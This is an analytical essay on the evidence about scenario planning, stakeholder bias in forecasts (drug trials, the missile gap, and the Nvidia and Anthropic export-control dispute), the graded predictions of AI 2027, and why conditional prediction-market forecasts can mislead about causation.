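Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso (2023), in *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design*, had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. They asked 11 employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students to choose between two product concepts by weighing profit against environmental damage. Participants had ten minutes to choose, then filled in a questionnaire about how they had decided. They then chose between two new concepts, and this time some of them also saw two future scenarios for each concept. Afterwards they filled in the questionnaire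 again.

The scenario group's ratings improved relative to the control group's on six of seven good practices, such as using clear criteria and considering uncertainty, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest, for considering uncertainty, was about half a point on a scale from 0 to 4, and people who have just read two scenarios are bound to feel that they considered uncertainty. On three of the six practices, the scenario group's ratings hadn't risen, and the control group's had fallen further. The scenario group did worse than the control group on examining alternatives, which scenarios are supposed to encourage.

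A 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis used company results instead of self-ratings. It found that firms that used scenario planning grew faster and made more money. But Phadnis and colleagues note that strong firms may be more likely to take up scenario planning, which would confound the comparison.

### Too many ways for Canada to break up

Philip Tetlock, who later led the team that won the intelligence community's tournament, tested whether scenarios make forecasts more accurate and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which covers almost 20 years of experts' predictions. He borrowed a technique from consultants, who ask clients to imagine a wider range of futures and build a full story about how each could come about. His experts did this for the possible break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy.

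Collins's book review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, describes the Canadian exercise, which took place around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. The experts' probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. Tetlock then asked them for the probability of each of many detailed futures, which combined separatist election wins, referendum results, recessions and degrees of bitterness. These probabilities added up to 158% on average.

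Tetlock had sorted his experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many ideas and are wary of grand theories. The foxes made better forecasts in the rest of the study, but they did worse than the hedgehogs in the scenario exercise, where their probabilities added up to 209%. According to a blog post on Econlib, the foxes who specialised in the subject made the biggest errors, while the hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at odd ideas protected them.

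Considering several routes to an outcome can easily inflate its estimated probability. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to Canada breaking up and 80% to it staying together. She then considers four routes to a break-up and gives each 15% because each seems plausible, for a total of 60%. She still gives 80% to Canada staying together, so her probabilities add up to 140%. Scenario exercises often end with a request to scale the numbers back to 100%. If she does this, the chance of a break-up becomes 60 ÷ 140, or about 43%, more than double her original estimate, although she has learned nothing new about Canada. Canada did stay together, so the change worsens her Brier score from 0.08 to 0.37.

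Something like this happened to Tetlock's foxes. When they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, they didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. According to Econlib, the exercise led the experts to raise their probabilities for events that never happened. Tetlock's explanation is that the stories were vivid and plausible, so it became "increasingly taxing" to keep every other possibility in mind.

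According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was stronger when scenarios were more detailed, when they described change instead of the status quo, and when the participants were experts in the subject rather than other professionals. AI scenarios are usually long, detailed and about enormous change, and specialists read them, so all three conditions apply.

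LeCompte calls the evidence that the exercises reduced accuracy limited. That seems fair, because they covered only two topics, and the inflated probabilities would have looked wise if Quebec had left Canada. But probabilities that total 158% or 209% are wrong whatever happens in Canada. One benefit was that exercises about the past helped experts remember their earlier predictions more accurately.

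Anthropic's paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so readers can't check whether they add up to more than 100%. But readers can estimate their own. An aide could write down the chances of a long American lead in 2028, a short one, and no lead, both before and after reading the paper. If the chance of no lead has risen, the aide should be able to name a fact in the paper that justifies the increase.

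### Forty-five minutes of training

The intelligence community's tournament provided a larger test of scenarios and forecasting. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how Tetlock's team randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training in the first year, which ran from September 2011 to April 2012. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught forecasters to think up new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

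Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, and others worked in teams. The table shows the Brier score for each kind of training, averaged over these three ways of working. It covers questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario training | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
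| Probability training | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. If the two kinds of training were equally good, a gap this large between them would appear by chance about 3% of the time. Almost all the gain from scenario training came in the first week, when forecasters had the least information. After that, it made little difference, and in the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with none. Probability training helped throughout.

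This result is compatible with Tetlock's earlier finding that scenarios made forecasts worse, because the tournament's scenario training warned against the errors he had found. It taught people not to predict too much change and not to give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Imagining more futures can help people if they keep track of the total probability, but can mislead them otherwise.

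The forecasters also learned to produce their own scenarios, which is different from reading one by somebody who wants a law passed. The trial therefore supports the AI Futures Project's advice that officials and advocates should write scenarios themselves more than it supports relying on published ones. It is also some evidence that a short lesson in probability would help an official more than a lesson in scenarios.

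The evidence for scenario training covers one year, because Mellers and colleagues kept only the most effective methods for the second. The participants were volunteers, 83% of them men, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate education. They chose which questions to answer, so the researchers adjusted the main comparison for each question's difficulty, but not the averages in the table. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of probability training, which targeted common errors, improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years of tournaments.

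Even good training can't prepare forecasters for every surprise. One question asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had happened in the past, and lowered the figure as the weeks went by. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average error score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. Using scenarios to imagine such clashes would not necessarily have made forecasters more accurate overall, because a forecaster who raised the odds of every event they could imagine would do badly on most other questions.

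### Tabletop exercises

Many people in AI policy play through scenarios, as in the tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027*. Playing is more demanding than reading a paper because other players can respond in ways the organiser didn't plan.

But results from other fields give reasons for caution. Each game follows one course of events, as the transport experts did before lunch, and the organiser chooses the starting point and the rules. A player who spends a day as a president facing an AI takeover has imagined that future in much more detail than any other, and this is the condition that raised the probabilities Tetlock's experts gave. Parker also warns about production blocking, in which people who discuss ideas together come up with fewer than the same people would separately, because they can't develop their own ideas while discussing someone else's. He recommends letting people write down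 ideas separately before the discussion.

Organisers could borrow the designs of the better experiments. They could randomly assign players to a game in which China stays close behind whatever the US does or one in which chip controls open up a long US lead, and see whether the two groups favour different policies afterwards. They could also ask every player for probabilities before and after the game, on questions that will resolve within a year, and compare their scores with those of people who only read a briefing. If the players changed their minds but didn't forecast any better, the game would have persuaded them without informing them.

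The main studies compare as follows.

| Study | What it measured | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phadnis and colleagues, one scenario | Changed minds | Same experts before and after | Opinions moved towards investments that suited the scenario | No control group |
| Phadnis and colleagues, several scenarios | Changed minds and choices | Same experts before and after | Confidence stayed level, and choice of the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% | No control group, and 27 people made all the choices |
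| Schoemaker | Confidence | Same students before and after | Less confident | No control group |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | Confidence | Students without scenarios | More confident | Unfamiliar subjects, with no check on accuracy |
| Gong and colleagues | Choices | Random assignment to scenarios or forecasts | More robust choices with scenarios | Imaginary fishery and neutral scenarios |
| Meissner and Wulf | Framing bias and decision quality | Traditional planning tools | Less bias and better decisions | Students rated their own decisions |
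| Parolin and colleagues | Decision practices | People without scenarios | Six of seven ratings improved, none significantly | 47 people who rated themselves |
| Tetlock's Canada exercise | Forecasts | Same experts before and after | Totals rose to 158%, and foxes became less accurate | Few subjects, so accuracy depended on a handful of events |
| Mellers and colleagues | Forecasts | Random assignment to scenario, probability or no training | Scenario training helped, and probability training helped more | One year of data on scenario training |

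## Does an author's stake change what the scenario says?

Most experiments on scenarios test the people who read them or work through them. To test the authors, a researcher could give a hundred analysts the same facts about chips and Chinese AI labs, promise half of them a bonus if Congress tightens export controls and the other half a bonus if it loosens them, and compare the scenarios they write. Nobody appears to have run that experiment. The nearest evidence comes from other fields, where people with a stake made claims that somebody later checked against events or against claims by people with a different stake.

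### Who pays for the trial

Medicine has the most data. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, and most published trials declare who paid, so researchers can sort them by sponsor. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, in which Lundh and colleagues combined 75 studies covering more than 8,000 trials. They found that industry-sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as other trials to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions. If 50 out of 100 other trials reported that a drug worked and 50 drew favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored trials would be about 64 and 67.

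The sponsored trials were no worse than the others on most standard checks of method, such as proper randomisation, and they did more to keep patients and doctors from knowing who was getting which treatment. A reader who checked the methods would therefore have missed the slant. It probably comes from choices companies make before a trial starts or after it ends, such as which rival drug to test against, at what dose, and whether to publish. A scenario author makes the same kind of choice when comparing a favoured policy with doing nothing.

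Trials paid for by rivals help test a more innocent explanation, that a company knows its own drugs and mostly pays for trials it expects to win. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones* covers two diabetes drugs, pioglitazone and rosiglitazone. Results and conclusions were more favourable to a drug when its own maker paid and less favourable when a competitor did. Inside knowledge explains this poorly, because if both companies knew which drug was better, they would expect the same drug to win.

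A similar study, *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, looked at 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs, often other statins. The conclusions favoured the drug under test in 49% of trials and its rival in 15%, and trials funded by the tested drug's maker were much more likely to favour it. All but three trials measured only a stand-in for health, such as cholesterol level, and not whether patients lived longer. Anthropic's 12-to-24-month lead is likewise a stand-in for the security and freedom that officials care about.

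Clinical trials still tend to favour the sponsor when industry provides only part of the funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports on 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

The mechanism that biases clinical trials also applies to AI scenarios, because trial and scenario authors both choose the comparison, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over. Even a slanted trial has outcomes from real patients, whereas nobody has data from 2028. That gives a scenario's author more room to slant the result, but nobody has measured how much of that room authors use. Lundh and colleagues also compared thousands of trials of similar design, and there are too few scenarios about chip controls to do the same.

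### Errors that don't follow the money

People with a stake don't always err in their own favour. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared the predicted and actual costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The predictions were too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. The estimates came largely from the regulators rather than industry, and the regulators had a reason to make their own rules look cheap.

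Many of the overestimates occurred because agencies expected a rule to do more than it did. Suppose an agency expects to remove 100 tonnes of pollution at $10 a tonne, and the rule removes only 70 tonnes at that price. The rule costs $700 instead of $1,000, so the agency overestimated both the total cost and the benefit. The two main American agencies in the sample overestimated the cost per unit of pollution or risk reduced about as often as they underestimated it.

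The exception was rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits. Their predicted unit costs were consistently too high, partly because firms found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen. This is awkward for Anthropic, because if analysts tend to underrate how well firms adapt to a restriction, they may also underrate how well Chinese labs and chipmakers will adapt to export controls, whatever the analysts' motives. The comparison is only suggestive, though, since Huawei can't buy extreme ultraviolet machines the way American power plants could buy better equipment on the open market.

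The sample is also small. If high and low errors were equally likely, at least 12 of the 18 would still be too high about 12% of the time.

Energy scenarios look closer to AI scenarios, because oil companies publish long stories about the future of a market they depend on. *Institutional decarbonization scenarios evaluated against the Paris Agreement 1.5 °C goal* (Brecha, Ganti and colleagues, 2022) used one method to estimate how much warming each of six scenarios implied. Four came from oil companies (two from BP and one each from Shell and Equinor) and two from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. Only the IEA's Net Zero 2050 scenario met the paper's criteria for the Paris goal. All four oil company scenarios failed, most by a significant margin, but so did the IEA's other scenario.

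This is weaker evidence about stakes than it looks. Only one of the six scenarios passed, and two of the six came from the IEA, so the pass would land on the IEA a third of the time even if the author made no difference. Failing the test also doesn't make a scenario inaccurate. The world may well miss the Paris goal, in which case an oil company's picture of 2050 could turn out closer to the truth than the IEA's. Brecha and colleagues do show that a common test can check a claim about what a scenario implies long before 2050. Several of them work at Climate Analytics, an institute that advises governments on meeting the Paris goal, so they weren't neutral either, but it matters more that anyone can rerun their method.

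### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). In November 1959, the Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General James Walsh, forecast that the Soviets would have about 250 operational ICBMs by mid-1961, 185 of them on launchers, and 800 by mid-1963, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The Air Force stood to get more money for its own missiles if people believed him.

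In September 1961 the American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Walsh's figure for launchers that summer was therefore at least seven times too high. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which contains the estimate, attributes the change to new information. The same information strongly supported the agencies' existing figure for medium-range missiles, so better evidence didn't lower every estimate.

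A stake is one explanation for Walsh's number, but the Soviets were also lying about their missiles. President Eisenhower knew this, partly from photographs taken by U-2 spy planes, but he wouldn't share the secret evidence with his opponents, and they didn't believe his reassurances. Without the photographs, the public couldn't tell whether an insider was knowingly exaggerating or just overestimating. Some people with a stake didn't add to the scare. Bernard Schriever, the general in charge of building the Air Force's missiles, also gained from it, but Weapons and Warfare credits him with not joining in.

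Of these cases, the missile gap is the most like a race narrative about AI. It had a secretive rival, an interested estimator and a claim that America was about to fall behind. But people remember it because the alarm was false, and a justified alarm would be less famous, so it can't show how often interested alarms are wrong. Walsh at least gave numbers with dates, so readers can measure how far off he was. Anthropic's bad branch has a date and a rough gap of "a few months", but no numbers for the hacking, exports or military power that are supposed to follow.

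### Two companies, one policy

Export controls offer a comparison close to the diabetes drug one, because two well-informed American companies with opposite interests make claims about the same policy. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and says tighter chip controls will preserve the American lead. Nvidia sells the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says controls speed up the development of China's own chip industry.

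Nvidia has argued against US chip export controls for years. When the Biden administration proposed wider controls in January 2025, the company published a statement calling the rule "misguided", and Fortune (2025) quotes it as saying that the rules "would do nothing to enhance US security". In May 2025, DW reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called the controls a failure and said they had given Chinese chipmakers "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. In written remarks to Congress in December 2026, he argued that banning all chip sales would push China to build up its domestic industry. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) reports both that argument and his interest in it. In 2025, Huang complained to investors that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American companies.

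Lawmakers have noticed the stake. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of putting national security at risk to boost Nvidia's profits. Huang told the committee he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China. Anthropic gets gentler treatment, although Congress would help the company against its competitors by taking its advice.

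Anthropic and Nvidia both warn about Chinese self-sufficiency in chips. Anthropic says gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment speed it up, while Nvidia blames the controls themselves. Both can be right, because equipment helps China make its own chips, and a ban on selling finished chips to China gives Chinese firms a reason to buy domestic ones.

The companies are also partly answering different questions. Anthropic's main claim is about the gap between AI models in 2028, while Nvidia's is about who will supply the world's chips and gives no date. Controls could slow Chinese labs for years while helping Huawei in the long run, so an official could believe both companies and still not know what to do. Huang's *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate narrows the disagreement further, because he wants America to get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other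 country. The dispute is over chips a step behind the best, such as Nvidia's H200, which the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy.

Later events count against Nvidia's version. If selling American chips kept China dependent on them, Beijing should have welcomed its firms' purchases, or the firms should at least have kept buying. But Beijing urged companies to use home-grown chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong, according to *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Nvidia can reply that the earlier controls had already taught Beijing not to rely on America. In an interview carried by *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), Huang said Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, and an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* puts its 2025 share at 55%.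 That drop fits Nvidia's story, but Beijing's chip programmes began long before the controls, and no one can know how much Nvidia's share would have fallen without the controls.

Both companies now face a test from a tougher policy. On 19 November 2026, new American rules took effect that stop data centres outside the US from providing significant computing power to Chinese clients without a licence. Anthropic had wanted this loophole, among others, closed. Tencent's president told investors that the rules could slow development of a future model and that they set "everyone back in China". Alibaba said it might scale back its plans for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. Domestic supply can't fill the gap quickly, since China's top chipmaker, SMIC, is running at 98% of capacity and buyers such as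 DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest chips.

The evidence so far supports Anthropic's claim that compute is a binding constraint, and it comes from executives who were giving their own shareholders bad news. It also supports Nvidia's position, because Kok and colleagues report that firms now treat home-grown chips as a priority rather than a back-up plan. Two weeks of evidence is too little to show which effect will be larger. The early signs are in plans and statements, with no change yet in what Chinese models can do.

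Both positions have supporters who don't share either company's financial interest. David Feith, a former State Department official at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues for controls in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Chinese state media take Nvidia's side, as in the Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026), where Chinese experts say American pressure could speed up the shift to domestic chips. Neither Feith nor the Global Times is disinterested, however.

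When readers could have guessed a company's position from its interests, they learn very little from hearing the company state it. Suppose there is a 95% chance that Nvidia would say controls backfire if they do, and a 70% chance that it would say so even if they don't, because it wants the sales. A reader who started at 50% should then move only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70), or about 58%. If Anthropic is equally predictable in the other direction, its statement should move the reader back to 50%. An admission against a company's interest should change the estimate much more. If there is a 20% chance that Nvidia would say controls were holding China back when that was true, and a 1% chance when it wasn't, hearing it should move the reader from 50% to about 95%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any author whose position is predictable, so the reader has to look at the evidence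 behind the conclusion.

### Predictions with dates on them

Amodei's January 2025 essay on export controls was an early version of *2028*. In it, he gave 2026 or 2027 as the likely date for transformative AI and wrote that building it would take millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the US would have such AI. Otherwise, only the US and its allies would, at least for a time.

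Amodei's forecast isn't wrong yet, because its window runs to the end of 2027, although Anthropic has since moved the date to 2028. He has a reason to err on the early side, because investors and officials in a hurry like early dates, but one forecast that hasn't come due isn't enough evidence that he habitually does.

The condition about chips is easier to check. Before the November rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese firms would be able to use the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100 chips in overseas data centres at the end of 2026. Kok and colleagues also report an analyst's estimate that overseas centres supply roughly 30% of Chinese firms' AI computing power, which would imply a total equivalent to about 3.3 million H100s. This is a crude calculation, since the two sources may count differently, and many companies share the chips.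 But it suggests that China got millions of chips while the controls were in force, which is the scenario Amodei wanted to avoid. His defenders would say that the controls leaked, and that Chinese models have stayed close for the reason he gave.

ChinAI quotes him as writing that even if the two countries' AI systems were at parity, China could direct more talent and money to military uses and perhaps take a commanding lead in everything. Nobody can test this claim yet because the systems haven't reached parity.

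*AI 2027* made many more predictions that events could contradict. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It gave each one a pace, where 1 means that events happened on schedule and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that leading AI companies would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, six months after publication, which is a pace of about a third.

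The group estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the story. In the story, AI takes over its own development during 2027, starting 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would start after 32 months, at the end of 2027.

Some individual results were:

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
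| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Lead of the top American lab over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The wrong forecast about the American labs matters for Anthropic's claim that a lead gives a company room for caution, because how much caution the top lab can take depends on how far ahead it is of its nearest rival. The reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who doubted that one company would pull well ahead has been right so far.

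Later in 2026 the group raised its grade, putting progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an AI that can replace a leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. The group also removed older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 coding scores, one of its clearest misses. That is reasonable for measuring the current pace, but it means the two grades aren't comparable. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since the first grading, and valuations have roughly caught up.

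The scenario's record on China is mixed. It forecast well that Chinese models would be about six months behind in 2026. Its authors now estimate a gap of about four months on a broad index of tests, though they think the index may understate it. But in the scenario, Beijing also recognizes the importance of AI in mid-2026, brings its AI companies together and commits to getting chips. The authors think this hasn't happened. The scenario was therefore wrong, at least on timing, about the step that turned competition into a full national race.

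The scenario's misses mostly overstate the speed of AI progress, as one would expect from a group that warns about fast progress, but the group's stake may not be the cause. Forecasters in a separate survey made the same mistake about the coding test, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 when the real figure was 81%, though they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. If outsiders err in the same direction, the most likely cause is something they share with the authors, such as the habit of extending a steep trend. The authors had also warned that the scenario ran faster than they expected, so real progress was likely to lag behind it.

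They graded their own work, which is a problem, although not all their choices were flattering. Averaging the individual predictions would have given them 75%, or 84% at the median. They averaged over categories instead, which gave a lower figure, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute and would have dominated the result. They were more lenient with the written parts of the story. For example, they marked as accurate the claim that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, which few people would have disputed in 2025. A larger test is coming soon, because the story has the leading company reach $55 billion in annualised revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion in 2026, which anyone will be able to check.

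### Bias or inside knowledge

Defenders of interested authors point out that companies often know more than outsiders, which could explain why their claims differ from a professor's. But Kokotajlo's history is some evidence against giving the inside position too much credit. In 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, he wrote a blog post forecasting the years up to 2026. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who missed the date could take it for a slightly garbled history. Alexander had just written *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, so this is hardly an independent review. Still, whatever the forecast got right came from skill or luck, not from OpenAI's secrets.

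If insiders' claims reflect knowledge, their errors should be smaller than outsiders' and fall on both sides, whereas if the claims reflect a stake, the errors should lean towards what the author wants. Detecting that lean takes several predictions. By chance, at least ten of an author's twelve errors would favour the author only about 2% of the time. Amodei's essay gives one date. Huang's claim that controls speed up Chinese chipmakers has no date or quantity, so it can't be counted.

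Inside knowledge should make an author surer about some subjects than others. If Anthropic were reporting only what it knows, it would be much less confident about how Beijing would react to a long American lead than about the value of compute. But *2028* discusses both with almost the same confidence. Similarly, Huang knows the chip market but speaks just as firmly about national security.

Cases where only the stake or only the evidence changes also help answer the question. The group behind *AI 2027* kept the same donors and the same cause throughout, but during 2025 three of its forecasters pushed back their dates for an AI that outdoes the best programmers, towards the more cautious view of the forecasting company FutureSearch. Two of the three brought their dates forward again in early 2026. Later dates are bad for a group that raises money by warning of near-term danger, so the move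 in 2025 suggests that the evidence, or at least the mood among forecasters, counted for more than the stake. Nvidia is a murkier example. While Huang was out of his job for 11 days in November 2026, the company stopped shipping the H200 to China although it had American approval, and ABC News reports that he has been arguing for Chinese sales again since his return. The political risk to Nvidia changed in those 11 days without any change in the science of chips.

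The cleanest check is to compare what a company tells lawmakers with what it tells people who can punish it for being wrong. Tencent's president had no obvious reason to exaggerate his troubles on an earnings call. When Anthropic sells shares to the public, it will have to disclose the risks to its business, including competition from China, and investors can sue if it misleads them. If the prospectus describes Chinese labs as a few months behind and held back by a shortage of chips, it will match *2028*. If Anthropic instead tells investors that cheap Chinese models could undercut Claude even with the controls in place, Congress should ask why *2028* includes that outcome only in the scenario where Washington ignores Anthropic's advice.

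## Can a conditional forecast show what a policy would cause?

Accurate conditional forecasts can lead an official to the wrong choice, even when the forecasters have no stake in the policy. A policy can be a sign of an outcome as well as a cause of it, and a conditional forecast mixes the two. The number of fire engines sent to a house, for example, reflects how bad the fire is and also affects how much damage it does.

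### When a good policy looks harmful

Suppose Congress is considering tighter export controls on chips because it worries that China will reach parity, meaning that its best AI models will match America's. The chance of parity depends mostly on how close Chinese labs already are to a breakthrough. American officials know this from secret intelligence, but forecasters don't. The threat is high if the labs are close and low if they aren't, and we assume the two are equally likely.

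In this invented example, officials tighten the controls in 80% of high-threat cases and 20% of low-threat cases. If the threat is high, the chance of parity is 50% with tighter controls and 60% without them. If the threat is low, it is 10% with them and 20% without. Tightening therefore lowers the chance of parity by 10 percentage points whatever the threat. These numbers give the following results in 100 such cases.

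| Threat | Controls | Cases | Cases where China reaches parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Tightened | 40 | 20 |
| High | Not tightened | 10 | 6 |
| Low | Tightened | 10 | 1 |
| Low | Not tightened | 40 | 8 |

Officials tighten the controls in 50 cases, and China reaches parity in 20 + 1 = 21 of them, or 42%. They leave the controls alone in the other 50, and China reaches parity in 6 + 8 = 14, or 28%. A perfectly accurate forecaster who doesn't know the threat would therefore forecast a 42% chance of parity if Congress tightens the controls and 28% if it doesn't. An official who took this forecast as advice would leave the controls alone.

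If officials tightened the controls in all 100 cases, China would reach parity in 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.1 = 30 of them. If they never tightened, it would reach parity in 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.2 = 40. Tightening therefore causes the risk to fall from 40% to 30%, even though the conditional forecasts put the risk 14 points higher with tightening than without it.

The risk is 14 points higher when officials tighten controls because of confounding. The threat is high in 80% of the cases where officials tighten and 20% of the cases where they don't, and a high threat adds 40 points to the risk. The difference in threat raises the average risk by 0.6 × 40 = 24 points, while the controls lower it by only 10.

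Confounding can also make a policy look more effective than it is. Suppose officials tighten controls in 20% of high-threat cases and 80% of low-threat ones, perhaps because chip sellers lobby hardest when Chinese labs are buying the most. The conditional forecasts then become 18% with tighter controls and 52% without. The controls seem to cut the risk by 34 points, more than three times their real effect.

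Scoring forecasts doesn't fix this, because the conditional answer gets a better Brier score than the causal one. In the original example, a forecaster who says 42% will average about 0.49 when officials tighten, and one who gives the causal figure of 30% will average about 0.52, which is worse. A trader who sold tickets on parity at 30 cents would lose an average of 12 cents a ticket.

### Nominees and no-fly zones

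Real conditional markets have the same ambiguity. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) discusses the 2004 race for the Democratic presidential nomination. On 29 January, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets implied that John Edwards would win 55% of the two-party vote if the Democrats nominated him, and that John Kerry would win 50% if they nominated him instead. These prices don't by themselves show that the party should have chosen Edwards.

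But Edwards was behind in the delegate count, and traders gave him only a 15% chance of the nomination. To win it, he would probably have needed a brilliant campaign or a swing in public opinion towards his message, and either would also have helped him against President Bush. The price therefore estimated how he would do after coming from behind, so the Democrats couldn't use it to predict how he would do if they picked him because of the price.

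*Prediction market does not imply causation*, by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, gives an example from 2022. Traders on a play-money market put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone anywhere in Ukraine, and the implied chance if it didn't was 5.4%. A no-fly zone could well make nuclear war more likely, since NATO and Russian planes might clash. But declaring one would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might go on to send tanks. Traders who expected that would bid up the price for the no-fly-zone case even if they considered the zone itself harmless.

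### Two coins

Under Hanson's futarchy, the government commits itself to letting only the prices determine the choice, so an official's temperament or secret briefing can't influence it. Dynomight argues that this doesn't separate a policy's effects from what its adoption reveals, because the final price also reveals information.

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a bent coin lands heads. The organiser will flip the coin only if the final price is above 50 cents, and will otherwise refund everyone. A trader guesses that the chance of heads is 40%, but she isn't sure. If the true chance is 40% or lower, other traders will probably notice, the price will stay low, and she will get her money back. Her bet is most likely to count when her guess is too low, so she should bid more than 40 cents.

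One reader objected that this reasoning weakens as the price nears 50 cents, because a buyer who pushes the price past 50 cents makes the flip happen. The prices of unpopular options might then be too high while the best option still ranked first. Dynomight's second example is meant to show that even the ranking can be wrong.

Coin A has a 60% chance of heads, and everyone knows it. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. Without more information, A is one percentage point more likely to land heads.

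A trader should still pay more for B. If other people find out that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, the organiser will flip it, and her ticket will pay $1. If they find out that it always lands tails, its price will collapse and she will get a refund. She loses only if B always lands tails and nobody finds out in time.

If traders learn what kind of coin B is, they correct the price and the organiser flips the right coin. The organiser can choose the wrong coin by acting on the price before then. Suppose that each day the organiser is as likely to end the market as to reveal what kind of coin B is, and usually does neither. Let x be the fair price of a ticket on B before the reveal. Half the time, the market ends first and the ticket is worth 59 cents on average. The other half, the reveal comes first, and the ticket has a 59% chance of paying $1 and a 41% chance of returning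 x. So x = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41x), which gives about 74 cents.

That price is 15 cents too high, even at the moment of decision. If coin A had a 70% chance of heads, traders would still pay more for coin B, and the organiser could end up flipping B even though everyone knew its chance of heads was 11 points lower.

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money site Manifold, ran the simpler version as a live market that would reveal coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. Traders soon pushed coin B's price to about 90%, according to the site's newsletter piece *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user created extra markets on the two coins to try to fix the gap, but it remained. As Hanson points out, Dynomight accepted that the closing prices, after the reveal, did reflect causes.

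The newsletter's writer agreed that the flaw was real in this set-up but thought the set-up was artificial, like electoral districts drawn to let a minority win, because traders in real policies never know the exact odds and have no set date on which the truth will come out. The first point doesn't help much, because vaguer odds leave more for other people to find out. The second is more persuasive, though governments sometimes schedule intelligence reviews and official assessments before they decide.

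In another test, Manifold's users played rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles and let the market prices choose their moves. They won 4–3. The newsletter rightly didn't claim much for this, since someone choosing at random would win about half of such matches.

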